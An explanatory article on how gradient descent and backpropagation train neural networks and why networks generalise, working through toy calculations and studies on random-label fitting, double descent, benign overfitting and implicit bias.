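# Gradient descent, backpropagation and generalisation in neural networks, and what they imply for predicting model behaviour

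## How gradient descent and backpropagation train a network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Gradient descent is the standard method for setting those numbers. It changes them a little at a time, each time in a direction that lowers the network's error on a collection of examples. Backpropagation calculates that direction efficiently. Large language models, image generators and most other current AI systems are trained with some version of this procedure.

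The procedure fits into a few lines of code, and anyone who runs it can record every number it produces. Even with that full record, it is unclear how the trained network will behave on inputs that were not among the examples, which researchers call generalisation. They disagree about why networks so often generalise well, and more sharply about how far anyone can predict what a trained AI system will do in situations its developers never tried. Much of the disagreement concerns what a single training step does and does not depend on.

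### The loss and its slopes

A network takes an input x, such as the pixels of a photograph or text converted into numbers, and computes an output f(x; θ). Here θ is the list of the network's adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In the simplest design, the network consists of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the layer below by its own weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The nonlinearity is necessary because a stack of purely linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer could. Designers fix the layout, or architecture, in advance, and training changes only θ. In a large language model, θ can contain hundreds of billions of numbers.

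Training also needs a loss, which measures how badly the network is doing. For one example with input x and correct answer y, a simple choice is half the squared error, ½(f(x; θ) − y)². The loss on a set of examples, L(θ), is the average of their individual losses. Once the examples are fixed, L depends only on the parameters, so one can picture it as a landscape with one horizontal direction for each parameter and the loss as the height.

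The gradient, ∇L, is the list of slopes of that landscape at the current θ. It has one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone went up slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter against its slope:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The number η is the step size, or learning rate. The steeper a parameter's slope, the farther it moves, and η scales all the moves together. For small steps, the loss falls by roughly η times the sum of the squared slopes. A larger step is not guaranteed to lower the loss, because the slopes describe the loss only near the current point.

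### One step by hand

A network with two weights is enough to show the whole mechanism. Let

f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · x)

and take a single training example, x = 1 with target y = 1. Both weights start at 0.5, and the loss is ½(f − y)².

The forward pass runs from input to output. The first weight gives a = w₁x = 0.5. The ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so r = 0.5. The second weight gives the output f = w₂r = 0.25. The target is 1, so the loss is ½ × 0.75², or about 0.281.

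The backward pass applies the chain rule of calculus, by which the slope of a composite function is the product of the slopes of its parts. It starts at the loss and works back towards the input, and each step reuses a result from an earlier one.

| Slope of the loss with respect to | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| the output f | f − y | −0.75 |
| the weight w₂ | −0.75 × r | −0.375 |
| the ReLU's output r | −0.75 × w₂ | −0.375 |
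| the ReLU's input a | −0.375 × 1, the slope of ReLU for positive inputs | −0.375 |
| the weight w₁ | −0.375 × x | −0.375 |

Both slopes are negative, so raising either weight would lower the loss. With η = 0.4, each weight becomes 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.65. The output rises to 0.4225 and the loss falls to about 0.167. The small-step estimate of the drop in loss is 0.4 × (0.375² + 0.375²) = 0.1125, and the actual drop is 0.1145, so the slopes still predict the change well at this step size. Over the next three steps, the loss falls to 0.065, 0.013 and 0.001, and both weights approach 1.

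Any two positive weights whose product is 1 would fit this example perfectly, and all such pairs compute the same function. In a larger network, different sets of weights that fit the training data perfectly can compute different functions, and researchers disagree about which of these functions training reaches.

The same toy network can also fail to learn. If w₁ had started at −0.5, the ReLU's input would have been negative, so the network would have output 0 and the loss would have been 0.5, worse than before. Yet both slopes would have been exactly zero. The slope for w₂ would be zero because w₂ multiplies zero, and the slope for w₁ would be zero because the ReLU is flat for negative inputs. Gradient descent changes a parameter only when its slope is nonzero, so it would never change either weight, however large the error.

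### What the backward pass saves

A more obvious way to find slopes is to compute the loss, nudge a single parameter by a tiny amount, compute the loss again and divide the difference by the nudge. This works, but it takes an extra forward pass for every parameter. A model with a billion parameters would need a billion passes to make one update, and training takes a great many updates. The method is also inexact. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, point out that a large nudge misses the true slope, while a very small one makes the result unreliable because of the computer's rounding errors.

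The backward pass avoids the repetition because the parameters affect the loss through mostly the same intermediate values. In the table above, the slopes for both weights depend on the slope with respect to f. In a deep network, the slope at one unit is needed for every weight that feeds into that unit and for every layer beneath it. The backward pass calculates that slope once and reuses it, so it finds all the slopes in one sweep through the network.

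Baydin and colleagues say that computing a full gradient takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function, and typically two to three times as much. They also timed the methods on a standard test problem from physics, the free energy of a mixed fluid. With 8 variables, the backward method took 2.16 times as long as one evaluation of the function, and nudging took 6.93 times as long. With 50 variables the figures were 1.96 and 28.6, so the gap widens as variables are added. The ratio is often 4 to 5 according to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), and Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, gets exactly 3 for polynomial calculations when he counts only multiplications. These figures differ mostly because people count different things. Nobody disputes that the ratio has a ceiling that does not depend on the number of parameters.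 Mathematicians call this the cheap gradient principle, and it is the part that matters for large networks.

Backpropagation is this efficient only under two conditions. First, the computer has to keep the intermediate values from the forward pass, or recompute them, until the backward pass has used them, just as the slope for w₂ needed the value r. Second, the function must produce a single final number. Griewank stresses that no similar principle holds for a function with many outputs, where the amount of computation grows with the number of outputs. Developers therefore have to combine everything they want from a network into one loss before they can train on it this efficiently.

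### Where the method came from

Augustin-Louis Cauchy proposed gradient descent in 1847. The version used today also draws on statistics. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, studied how to find the level x at which the average response to an experiment equals a target α, when the experimenter sees only noisy individual responses. They showed that a suitable sequence of experiments still converges to x. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Stochastic approximation* gives the rule for choosing each new level as Xₙ₊₁ = Xₙ + aₙ(Yₙ − α), where Yₙ is the latest noisy measurement and aₙ is a step size. If Yₙ is the negative of a noisy slope estimate and α is zero, this rule is gradient descent with noisy gradients.

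Many people invented the backward pass. Griewank lists several from the 1960s onwards, who worked on chemical processes, electronic circuits and weather models, and counts himself among the later rediscoverers. The first published description is usually credited to Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki who says he had the idea in 1970. He wanted to know how rounding errors in the middle of a long calculation affect its final result. This is the same question as how a change in an intermediate value affects a network's loss. He published some of the work in English only in 1976, and did not promote it as a way of computing gradients.

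Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made backpropagation famous with *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986). They were interested in the hidden units, the ones between input and output, for which no example supplies a correct value. In one experiment they trained a network on facts about two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian. Each fact consisted of a person, a relationship and a second person, and the network had to produce the second person from the other two items. After 1,500 sweeps through 100 of the 104 facts, it also answered the remaining four correctly. Some hidden units had come to encode a person's nationality, generation or branch of the family, none of which was explicit in the input, where each person had a separate unit.

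The same paper makes two practical points that still hold. Weights have to start at small random values, because two hidden units with identical weights would receive identical gradients and stay identical. Gradient descent is also not guaranteed to find the lowest possible error, since it can stop at a local minimum. Rumelhart and colleagues reported that this very rarely mattered in practice. They had met poor local minima only in networks with barely enough connections for the task, and adding a few more connections created paths around them.

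### Mini-batches, momentum and Adam

Hardly anyone trains a network with the plain rule. The first change concerns the examples. Computing the exact gradient over millions of examples, only to take one small step, is wasteful. In practice the computer draws a random mini-batch of B examples and averages their gradients:

g = (1/B) · (∇ℓ₁ + ∇ℓ₂ + … + ∇ℓ_B)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on the i-th example of the batch. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses g in place of ∇L in the update. The average of g over random draws equals the full gradient, and the deviation of any single g shrinks as B grows. A step on 1,000 examples out of a million takes a thousandth of the computation of a full step and points in roughly the right direction, so many approximate steps reduce the loss more than a few exact ones for the same computation.

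A change in step size can partly compensate for a change in batch size. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what theorists can now calculate about training, describes a rule of thumb for SGD that if the batch size and step size are both doubled and the number of steps is halved, the parameters follow nearly the same path. Larger batches reduce the number of consecutive steps but use more computation in total.

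Momentum, which was already in the 1986 paper, carries part of the previous change over into the next one:

Δθₜ = −ηgₜ + μΔθₜ₋₁

The constant μ lies between 0 and 1 and is often 0.9. If the slope stays the same from step to step, the changes build up to 1/(1 − μ) times the plain step, or ten times for μ = 0.9. If the slope keeps changing sign, successive contributions cancel. Parameters therefore speed up along long, steady descents and bounce less across narrow valleys.

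Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, added a separate adjustment for every parameter. Their algorithm keeps two running averages for each one, m for the gradient and v for its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Both averages start at zero and so are too small at first. Adam corrects this by dividing by a factor that depends on the number of steps t so far, m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ), and then makes the update

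θ ← θ − η · m̂/(√v̂ + ε)

The default settings are η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, the last of which only prevents division by zero.

In the two-weight network, the first Adam step has m̂ = −0.375 and √v̂ = 0.375. Their ratio is −1, so each weight moves by η, from 0.5 to 0.501. Each weight would move the same distance if the slope were a hundred times larger. Kingma and Ba show that, in general, rescaling all gradients by a constant factor does not change the step, and that η is an approximate upper limit on how far any parameter moves in one step. When a parameter's slopes keep switching sign, m̂ is small compared with √v̂ and the parameter hardly moves.

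With Adam, a weak but consistent slope can move a parameter about as fast as a strong one, so an Adam step differs in direction from steepest descent. Two runs with the same examples and starting weights take different paths if they use different optimisers. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) places Adam among the most common adaptive optimisers in deep learning.

### How large a step can be

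The step size also has a limit, and simple algebra gives it. Near the bottom of a valley a smooth loss looks like a parabola. Take one parameter θ with its best value at c, and let

L(θ) = ½h(θ − c)²

The number h is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes as θ moves. The slope is h(θ − c), so one step of gradient descent gives

θₜ₊₁ − c = (θₜ − c) − ηh(θₜ − c) = (1 − ηh)(θₜ − c)

Each step multiplies the parameter's distance from its best value, c, by (1 − ηh), so t steps multiply it by (1 − ηh)ᵗ. If ηh is between 0 and 1, the parameter approaches c from one side. If ηh is between 1 and 2, the factor is negative but smaller than 1 in size, so the parameter overshoots c at each step but still gets closer. If ηh is above 2, which means h exceeds 2/η, each overshoot is larger than the last and the parameter diverges.

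With many parameters, the loss curves more in some directions than in others, and on a quadratic loss each direction follows the one-parameter rule separately. The steepest curvature, called the sharpness, determines whether the run is stable. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, give the example of a valley with curvature 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. At η = 0.09, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by −0.8 in the steep direction and 0.91 in the gentle one, so both distances shrink. At η = 0.11 the factors are −1.2 and 0.89, and the run diverges along the steep direction even though it converges along the gentle one. Standard momentum with coefficient μ raises the largest stable sharpness from 2/η to (2 + 2μ)/η.

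A neural network's loss is not a parabola, so a step size above the limit does not always make the weights diverge. In the two-weight example, the sharpness at w₁ = w₂ = 1 is 2, so the limit on η is 1, well above the step size of 0.4 used there. At η = 1.2, the formula predicts that each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by −1.4. The weights do overshoot by growing amounts at first, but they end up alternating between about 0.73 and 1.14, because the loss no longer has the parabola's shape further from the minimum.

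Real networks only partly behave this way. Cohen and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using the full gradient at every step. With a step size of η = 0.01, the sharpness rose during training until it reached the limit of 2/η = 200. The parameters then began to oscillate along the steepest direction, as the parabola predicts, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. With a quadratic loss, the run would have diverged. Here the loss began to fall again, unevenly, while the sharpness hovered at or just above the limit for the rest of training. When the researchers cut the step size partway through another run, the sharpness rose again until it reached the new, higher limit.

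The same pattern appeared across several architectures and tasks. Steps small enough to avoid the limit make training slow. In one comparison, such a run took 3,700 steps, while a run with a larger step size took 1,000. On standard networks for CIFAR-10, the steps had to be too small to be practical. The best explanation so far, as Simon and colleagues summarise it, is that the swings push the parameters towards flatter parts of the landscape, which brings the sharpness back down. With mini-batches, the sharpness does not settle at any particular value, though step size and batch size still influence it strongly.

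The learning rate η sets the speed of training. It also keeps the parameters out of regions where the loss curves too sharply, and so has some influence on which solution a run reaches.

### The same update in three stages

Developers build a large language model in stages. Every stage uses the same update rule, but the signal that starts the backward pass differs between stages.

The first and longest stage is pre-training. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of p, the probability it gave to the token that came next. If p was 0.2, the loss is about 1.61. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1, here −0.8, and for every other token's score it is the probability the model gave that token. The update therefore raises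 the correct token's score and lowers the others, especially those to which the model gave high probabilities. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces nearly everything the model can do by the end of pre-training.

Fine-tuning continues training from the pre-trained parameters on a much smaller set of examples, often questions paired with good answers. The loss is usually the same, though developers tend to compute it only on the answer's tokens and to use a smaller step size. The calculation treats the new examples as more text to predict and doesn't mark them as instructions, corrections or values. The updates adjust a network that already has internal features.

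In reinforcement learning, the examples come from the model itself. The model writes an answer, which is scored by a person, another model trained to predict people's ratings, or a program that checks whether code passes its tests. The update then makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable and those of low-scoring answers less probable. Backpropagation computes the gradient through the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens. It doesn't have to differentiate the scorer, so the scorer can be anything that returns a number.

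Pre-training and ordinary fine-tuning use text that is fixed before training starts, whereas in reinforcement learning the model trains on answers it writes itself. Each reinforcement learning update therefore changes the answers the model will write next, which are used for later updates.

### What an update depends on

Simon and colleagues list the ingredients of a training run as the architecture, the data, the objective and the learning rule with its starting values and settings. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden," they write, and they attribute the difficulty to the complex ways these ingredients interact. Once the code and settings are fixed, a single update depends only on the examples or scored answers in the current batch, the current parameters, the optimiser's stored averages, and the local slope, which the batch and parameters jointly determine. Earlier training affects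 the update only through the parameters, the stored averages and, in reinforcement learning, the answers the model now writes.

The effect of a training step depends on the current parameters, even when the output is the same. If the two-weight network starts with w₁ = 0.25 and w₂ = 1 instead of 0.5 and 0.5, the output is still 0.25 and the loss still 0.281. But the slopes are now −0.75 for w₁ and −0.1875 for w₂, and one step with η = 0.4 raises the output to about 0.59, compared with 0.42 for the original weights. The same error on the same example can therefore change two networks differently, which is one reason why an observer can't predict the effect of a given round of training from the training data alone.

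The update also has no term for why the network gave its answer. Intermediate values such as r enter the slopes as multipliers, but the loss is calculated only from outputs. A network that labels a photograph "cow" because of the animal's shape and one that does so because of the grass behind it have the same loss if they give the label the same probability. A language model's written reasoning is a partial exception, because it is part of the output and developers can score it. The internal calculations that produced the text are not included in the loss unless someone adds a term for them.

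An update can also change the network's output for inputs outside the training set. The first step raised the two-weight network's output at x = 3 from 0.75 to 1.27, while its output at x = −1 stayed at 0. Neither input had a target or contributed to the gradient. Both results follow from the shape of the function and the weights produced by a step on one example at x = 1.

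## Why good performance on new data was a surprise

Training lowers a network's loss on a fixed set of examples, and the updates use no other inputs. Statistical theory describes when low error on training examples carries over to new inputs, but in its standard form it gives no reason to expect this of large neural networks. They often do well on new inputs anyway, and researchers have spent a decade trying to explain why.

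### The classical account

The theory compares two numbers. Training error is the share of training examples that a model gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong among new examples from the same source. The classical result has this form:

test error ≤ training error + a term that grows with the richness of the model class

The model class, H, is the set of all functions the learner could return. The richer the class, the more likely it is to contain a function that matches the training examples by luck.

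The simplest version applies to a class with a finite number of functions, |H|. Take one function, chosen before anyone looks at the data, and n independent examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that its training error and test error differ by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2nε²). But a learner picks its function after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to cover every function in the class at once. The probability that at least one of them is off by more than ε is at most |H| times as large. Setting that probability equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

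gap ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

With 1,000 candidate functions, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most about 0.010, or one percentage point. With a million candidates, it is at most about 0.013. The bound depends on the class size only through its logarithm, so a class can be very large before the bound stops being useful.

Neural networks are well past that point. A network with 1.6 million parameters, each stored as a 32-bit number, has 2 to the power of 51.2 million possible settings, so ln|H| is about 35.5 million. For 50,000 training images, the bound is √(35,500,000/100,000), or about 19. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 19 carries no information. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would require about 1.8 billion images.

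For infinite classes, theorists replace ln|H| with other measures of richness. The best known is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the functions in the class can label in every possible way using two labels. It need not correspond to the number of parameters. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of the curves sin(αx), which have a single parameter and an infinite VC dimension. For neural networks, however, the VC dimension does grow with the number of weights, so using it does not solve the problem.

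Practitioners concluded that too small a model misses real patterns, while too large a model also fits chance patterns in the training data, which is called overfitting. They therefore expected test error to follow a U-shaped curve as model size increased, and thought a model with no training error was probably too large.

### Fitting random labels

A defender of the classical account could point out that the calculation above counts every possible setting of the parameters, including settings that gradient descent would never reach. If training only reaches a small, well-behaved subset, a bound for that subset might be informative.

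Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this idea. They replaced the label of each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 with one drawn at random from the ten classes, then trained standard networks with the same settings as for the original labels. They did the same with ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The table shows results for two versions of Inception, an image-recognition architecture. The CIFAR-10 version had 1,649,402 parameters.

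| Data | Regularisation | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true labels | augmentation, weight decay | 100% | 89.05% |
| CIFAR-10, true labels | none | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | none | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet, true labels | augmentation, dropout, weight decay | 92.18% | 77.84% |
| ImageNet, true labels | none | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet, random labels | none | 95.20% | 0.11% |
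| ImageNet, random labels | dropout, weight decay | 91.18% | 0.09% |

The networks memorised the random labels almost completely, but their accuracy on test images was no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, they could also fit images whose pixels the researchers had shuffled or replaced with noise. Zhang and colleagues say only that random labels increased training time by a small constant factor. A later retrospective, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, puts the factor at 1.5 to 3.5.

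Regularisation is any measure that discourages overfitting. Data augmentation trains on randomly cropped or recoloured copies of the images, weight decay penalises large weights, and dropout switches off random units during training. Turning all of them off reduced test accuracy by about 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 18 on ImageNet, where augmentation alone recovered 13. But even without regularisation, the ImageNet network got 59.8% right among 1,000 classes, so it was clearly generalising. Weight decay didn't stop Inception from memorising random labels, though an older network, AlexNet, failed to fit them with weight decay turned on.

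### What the experiment rules out

If a property of the network or its training limits the gap whatever the labels are, that limit must also hold for random labels. The gap on CIFAR-10 with random labels was about 0.9, so the limit must be at least that large. It therefore cannot explain why the gap was only 0.14 with true labels and no regularisation.

This rules out the standard explanations based on VC dimension, Rademacher complexity (how well a class of functions can match random labels) and uniform stability (how much replacing one training example can change the result in the worst case). None of these takes the actual labels into account. The reply about reachable settings also fails, at least in its simple form, because ordinary training did reach functions that fit arbitrary labels.

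The experiment does not rule out explanations that involve the data. Real labels have structure, and a network that could memorise anything may still tend towards functions that work on new data when such functions fit the training data. The experiment also does not rule out bounds that depend on the particular function training finds, or bounds that weight solutions by simplicity instead of counting them all equally.

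The architecture affects performance on new data too. Zhang and colleagues trained a fully connected network with 1,735,178 parameters, slightly more than their small Inception. Without regularisation, both networks fitted every CIFAR-10 training image, but the fully connected network got only 52.39% of the test images right, compared with Inception's 85.75%. Neither the number of parameters nor the fit to the training data can explain this 33-point difference, because both were practically the same for the two networks.

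The classical theorems remained true, but they no longer explained the successes that people most wanted to understand. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, these theorems give the conditions under which a learner is guaranteed to generalise for every possible source of data. A learner without this guarantee may still do well on the data it is actually used on.

### Bounds that take training into account

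After 2016, many theorists tried to tighten the bounds by using facts about trained networks, such as that their weights stay fairly close to their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that several of these bounds grew with more training data, even though test error fell. They trained five-layer networks on different numbers of handwritten digits from MNIST, another standard image collection. With n examples, test error fell roughly as n to the power of −0.43, while the bounds grew at least as fast as n to the power of 0.68. Ten times as much data cut the error by a factor of 2.7 and multiplied the bounds by at least 4.8. The bounds grew because the weights moved further from their starting values as the training set grew. This problem was less severe with larger batches.

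Nagarajan and Kolter then argued that the problem lies in a method that nearly all these bounds share. A uniform bound must hold for every function that training might produce, on almost every possible dataset. They constructed a case in which this requirement makes the bound useless, even if the bound covers only functions that training actually produces, all of which have tiny test error.

Their simplest case is a linear classifier with two labels, +1 and −1. A few coordinates of each input reveal the label, and a very large number, D, contain only random noise. The weights start at zero, and training adds each input, multiplied by its label, to the weights. With their choice of scales, the informative coordinates contribute 4 to the score for the correct label. On a training example, the noise coordinates add about 32, because training added that same noise to the weights. On a new example,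 the noise is unrelated to the weights, so its contribution has a typical size of 32√(n/D), where n is the number of training examples. If D is 10,000 times n, that is 0.32, far too small to outweigh the 4. The classifier therefore makes almost no errors on new data.

If we flip the sign of the noise in every training example and leave the labels alone, the score for the correct label becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every example wrong. Yet the flipped dataset was exactly as likely to be drawn as the original, because the noise is symmetric. A uniform bound has to cover this classifier on that dataset, where its error is 1 even though its true error is close to 0. The bound must therefore be close to 1, which is too large to be useful.

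The same thing happened in a trained network. Nagarajan and Kolter took points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to tell them apart. Test error fell as they added training data. But when they moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every moved point, even when the training set had about 60,000 points. The network's boundary separated the spheres well overall but bent around the individual training points.

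The result applies only to bounds that control the gap in both directions, as existing techniques do, and to training without explicit regularisation. Within those limits, it makes it unlikely that a more careful count of the reachable functions will be enough to explain generalisation, though another theory might still explain it.

### Double descent

The U-shaped curve is only part of a longer one. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) measured test error for models well beyond the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can just fit every training example. They trained a two-layer network with a fixed random first layer on 10,000 MNIST digits. As they added features, test error followed the expected U and peaked at 10,000 features, where the model was no better than guessing. It then fell again and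 ended below the lowest point of the U. They named this pattern double descent. A two-layer network with all its weights trained, on 4,000 digits in ten classes, reached the threshold at about 40,000 parameters, or only 50 hidden units.

A toy calculation shows why the error peaks at the threshold. Suppose there is one training example, and its label is wrong by 0.1. A model with a single weight, which multiplies a single feature x, has only one way to fit that label. If x is 0.05, the weight has to shift by 0.1/0.05 = 2, and the prediction for a new input with x = 1 is then off by 2. A model with 100 features, each around 1 in size, can fit the same label by shifting each weight by 0.001. The effects of these shifts mostly cancel on a new input, so the prediction changes by only about 0.01. It is also very unlikely that all 100 features are close to zero at once.

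At the threshold, only one fit to the noise is available, and it can be erratic. With more parameters, many fits exist and some are smoother. When Belkin and colleagues fitted ten points with 40 features and then with 4,000, the size of the fitted coefficients, suitably scaled, fell from about 695 to 159. Extra parameters help only if training finds one of the smoother fits, so double descent depends on a preference for small weights or something similar.

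Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same curve in standard image and translation networks. They replaced the parameter count with what they call effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a given training procedure can fit almost perfectly. Test error tends to peak where this complexity is close to the number of training examples. Longer training raises effective model complexity, so a large network's test error can fall, rise and fall again within one run. More data shifts the peak towards larger models, so a network that was well past the peak can end up at it. In one comparison, some translation models did worse with 18,000 sentence pairs than with 4,000.

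Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. The peak was strongest when some labels were wrong. With clean labels, CIFAR-10 produced only a plateau, but CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, still produced a peak. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the same work, says the effect appears when training uses no early stopping or regularisation. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) calls the effect practically irrelevant, partly for that reason. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows a similar curve for a linear model, so the effect is not specific to neural networks.

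Parameter count may also be the wrong measure of a network's complexity. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) estimates how many parameters a trained network effectively uses on test inputs, and finds that this number falls as the network grows past the threshold. If this effective count is the right measure, larger networks past the threshold are simpler on test inputs, and the old idea that excess complexity hurts performance on new data can still be true.

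### When fitting noise does little harm

Double descent shows that error can fall again beyond the threshold. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when a linear model can fit every wrong label and still predict nearly as well as the best possible model. The result applies to linear models that use the smallest weights that fit the data exactly.

Their answer depends on how the inputs vary. Suppose they vary a lot in k directions, which matter for prediction, and only slightly in a great many others. Up to constant factors, fitting the noise then adds

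(k/n + n/R) × the variance of the noise

to the test error, where R is the effective number of unimportant directions. With k = 10, n = 1,000 and R = 100,000, the extra error is about 2% of the noise variance. With R = 2,000 it is about 51%. So the model needs many more unimportant directions than examples, because that is where it can hide the noise. These directions must also be small enough in total not to distort what it learns about the important ones.

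This is called benign overfitting, and it explains why a bound on the gap is unsuitable here. If 15% of all labels are wrong at random, even a perfect predictor has a 15% error rate on new labels. A model with zero training error then has a gap of at least 0.15, however much data it was trained on.

The linear result doesn't transfer easily. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) proves that overfitting is generally not benign even in linear regression when the true relationship isn't linear, and *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) notes that far less is understood beyond linear regression. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, test error rose steadily as they corrupted more of the labels. Part of the rise must come from having fewer correct labels to learn from, but the experiments give no evidence that memorising wrong labels was harmless.

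Some of what a model has to memorise is real information rather than noise, but no rule predicts it. For example, most English verbs form the past tense with -ed, but the past tense of "go" is "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, built a mathematical model of this situation. A hidden linear rule labels most of the examples, and a coin flip labels the remaining fraction ε, which stand for the facts. The training data doesn't mark which examples are facts. The learner has to apply the rule to new inputs and also recall the label of every fact.

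A linear classifier cannot do well at both learning a rule and memorising exceptions to it (the "facts"). A very wide two-layer network with a fixed random first layer can, because the linear part of its features can capture the rule while the nonlinear part stores the facts. How well it works depends on the balance between the two parts. When 10% of the examples are facts and there are about 2.2 examples per input dimension, the best balance gives perfect recall of the facts and an error of 20.84% on the rule. The lowest error on the rule that any method could achieve, including methods that ignore the facts, is 20.08%.

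With more data, these networks fall further behind the best possible method. When they are trained with squared error, their error on the rule is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, while the best possible error is inversely proportional to the number itself. The rate is the same whether or not the network recalls the facts perfectly, so memorising does not cause the gap. Farné and colleagues also tried a version with photographs, in which cats and dogs followed the rule and cars had random labels. Networks with fixed features showed a trade-off between recalling the facts and applying the rule. The trade-off was much smaller in deeper networks that learned their own features.

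### Pre-training and fine-tuning

The experiments above mostly involve networks trained for many passes over a modest dataset. Language model pre-training, by contrast, often uses far more tokens than the model has parameters and rarely repeats most of the text. In 2018, Belkin and colleagues suggested that the classical regime might describe networks trained on ImageNet, because fitting a million examples with a thousand classes could take about a billion parameters. That estimate is rough, since a much smaller Inception network fitted 95% of the random labels, but the same reasoning applies more strongly to pre-training.

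A hypothetical model has 10 billion 32-bit parameters and is trained on 10 trillion tokens. If every token were an independent example, the finite-class bound on the gap in next-token error would be about 0.1, which is informative. But tokens in the same document are not independent. Treating each 1,000-token document as one example gives a bound of about 3.3, which is useless. Good performance on new data is less puzzling for this model, but the classical bound doesn't clearly explain it.

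When a model trains on a passage it hasn't seen before, its loss before the update already measures its performance on unseen text. If little of the training data is repeated, training loss and test loss are therefore nearly the same, and there is hardly any gap to explain. We still need to explain why the loss gets so low and what kind of function achieves it.

The puzzle applies fully to fine-tuning, where developers may use tens to thousands of examples to adjust all the parameters of a large model. For the same hypothetical model and 1,000 examples, the bound is about 10,500. A vast number of parameter settings fit those examples equally well, and the classical theory doesn't predict which of them training will find.

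Even a tight bound would not cover the harder problem of predicting how a model behaves on inputs from a different source than its training data, because every result in this section assumes the source is the same. A developer who fine-tunes a model on 1,000 customer-service conversations may well find that it performs almost as well on 200 more as on those 1,000. That result is little help in predicting what the model will do when someone gives it access to a company's servers.

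## The view that the training procedure selects solutions that generalise

On one influential view, networks generalise because, among the vast number of weight settings that can fit the training examples, gradient descent tends to end at ones that also work on new data. The loss is equally low for every perfect fit, so the preference comes from the way the updates move the weights. Researchers call this preference implicit bias. Theorists have proved what the bias is in a few simple models, but the evidence for realistic networks is less clear.

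### Two solutions to one equation

Even a linear model with two weights and one training example shows the effect. The model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the example has input (1, 2) and target 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit the example perfectly, so the solutions form a straight line.

With squared loss, the gradient is the error multiplied by the input, so every step moves the weights along the direction (1, 2). Weights that start at (0, 0) reach the line of solutions at (1, 2), and weights that start at (3, 0) reach it at (3.4, 0.8). Both solutions have zero loss, but they predict 1 and 3.4 for the new input (1, 0).

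The solution (1, 2) has the smallest norm, or length, of all the solutions. Its squared weights add up to 5, compared with 12.2 for (3.4, 0.8). Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, give the general reason. In a linear model, every gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the weights can move only within the span of those inputs, the set of all such sums. Suppose training starts at w₀ and reaches a solution w*. Any other solution gives the same outputs on the training inputs, so it differs from w* by some v that is perpendicular to all of them. Since w* − w₀ lies in the span, it is perpendicular to v too. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from w₀ to the other solution is

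|w* − w₀|² + |v|²

This is larger than |w* − w₀|², so gradient descent has reached the solution nearest its starting point. If it starts at zero, that is the solution with the smallest norm.

The proof assumes a linear model, data that some weights fit exactly, a loss, such as squared error, that is lowest at one finite output, and a run that reaches zero loss. Step size and batch size then make no difference to the final weights, and neither does momentum if the weights start at zero. The optimiser does matter. Adam divides each slope by its recent size, so in this example it moves both weights equally, from (0, 0) to about (1.67, 1.67), and predicts 1.67 for the new input.

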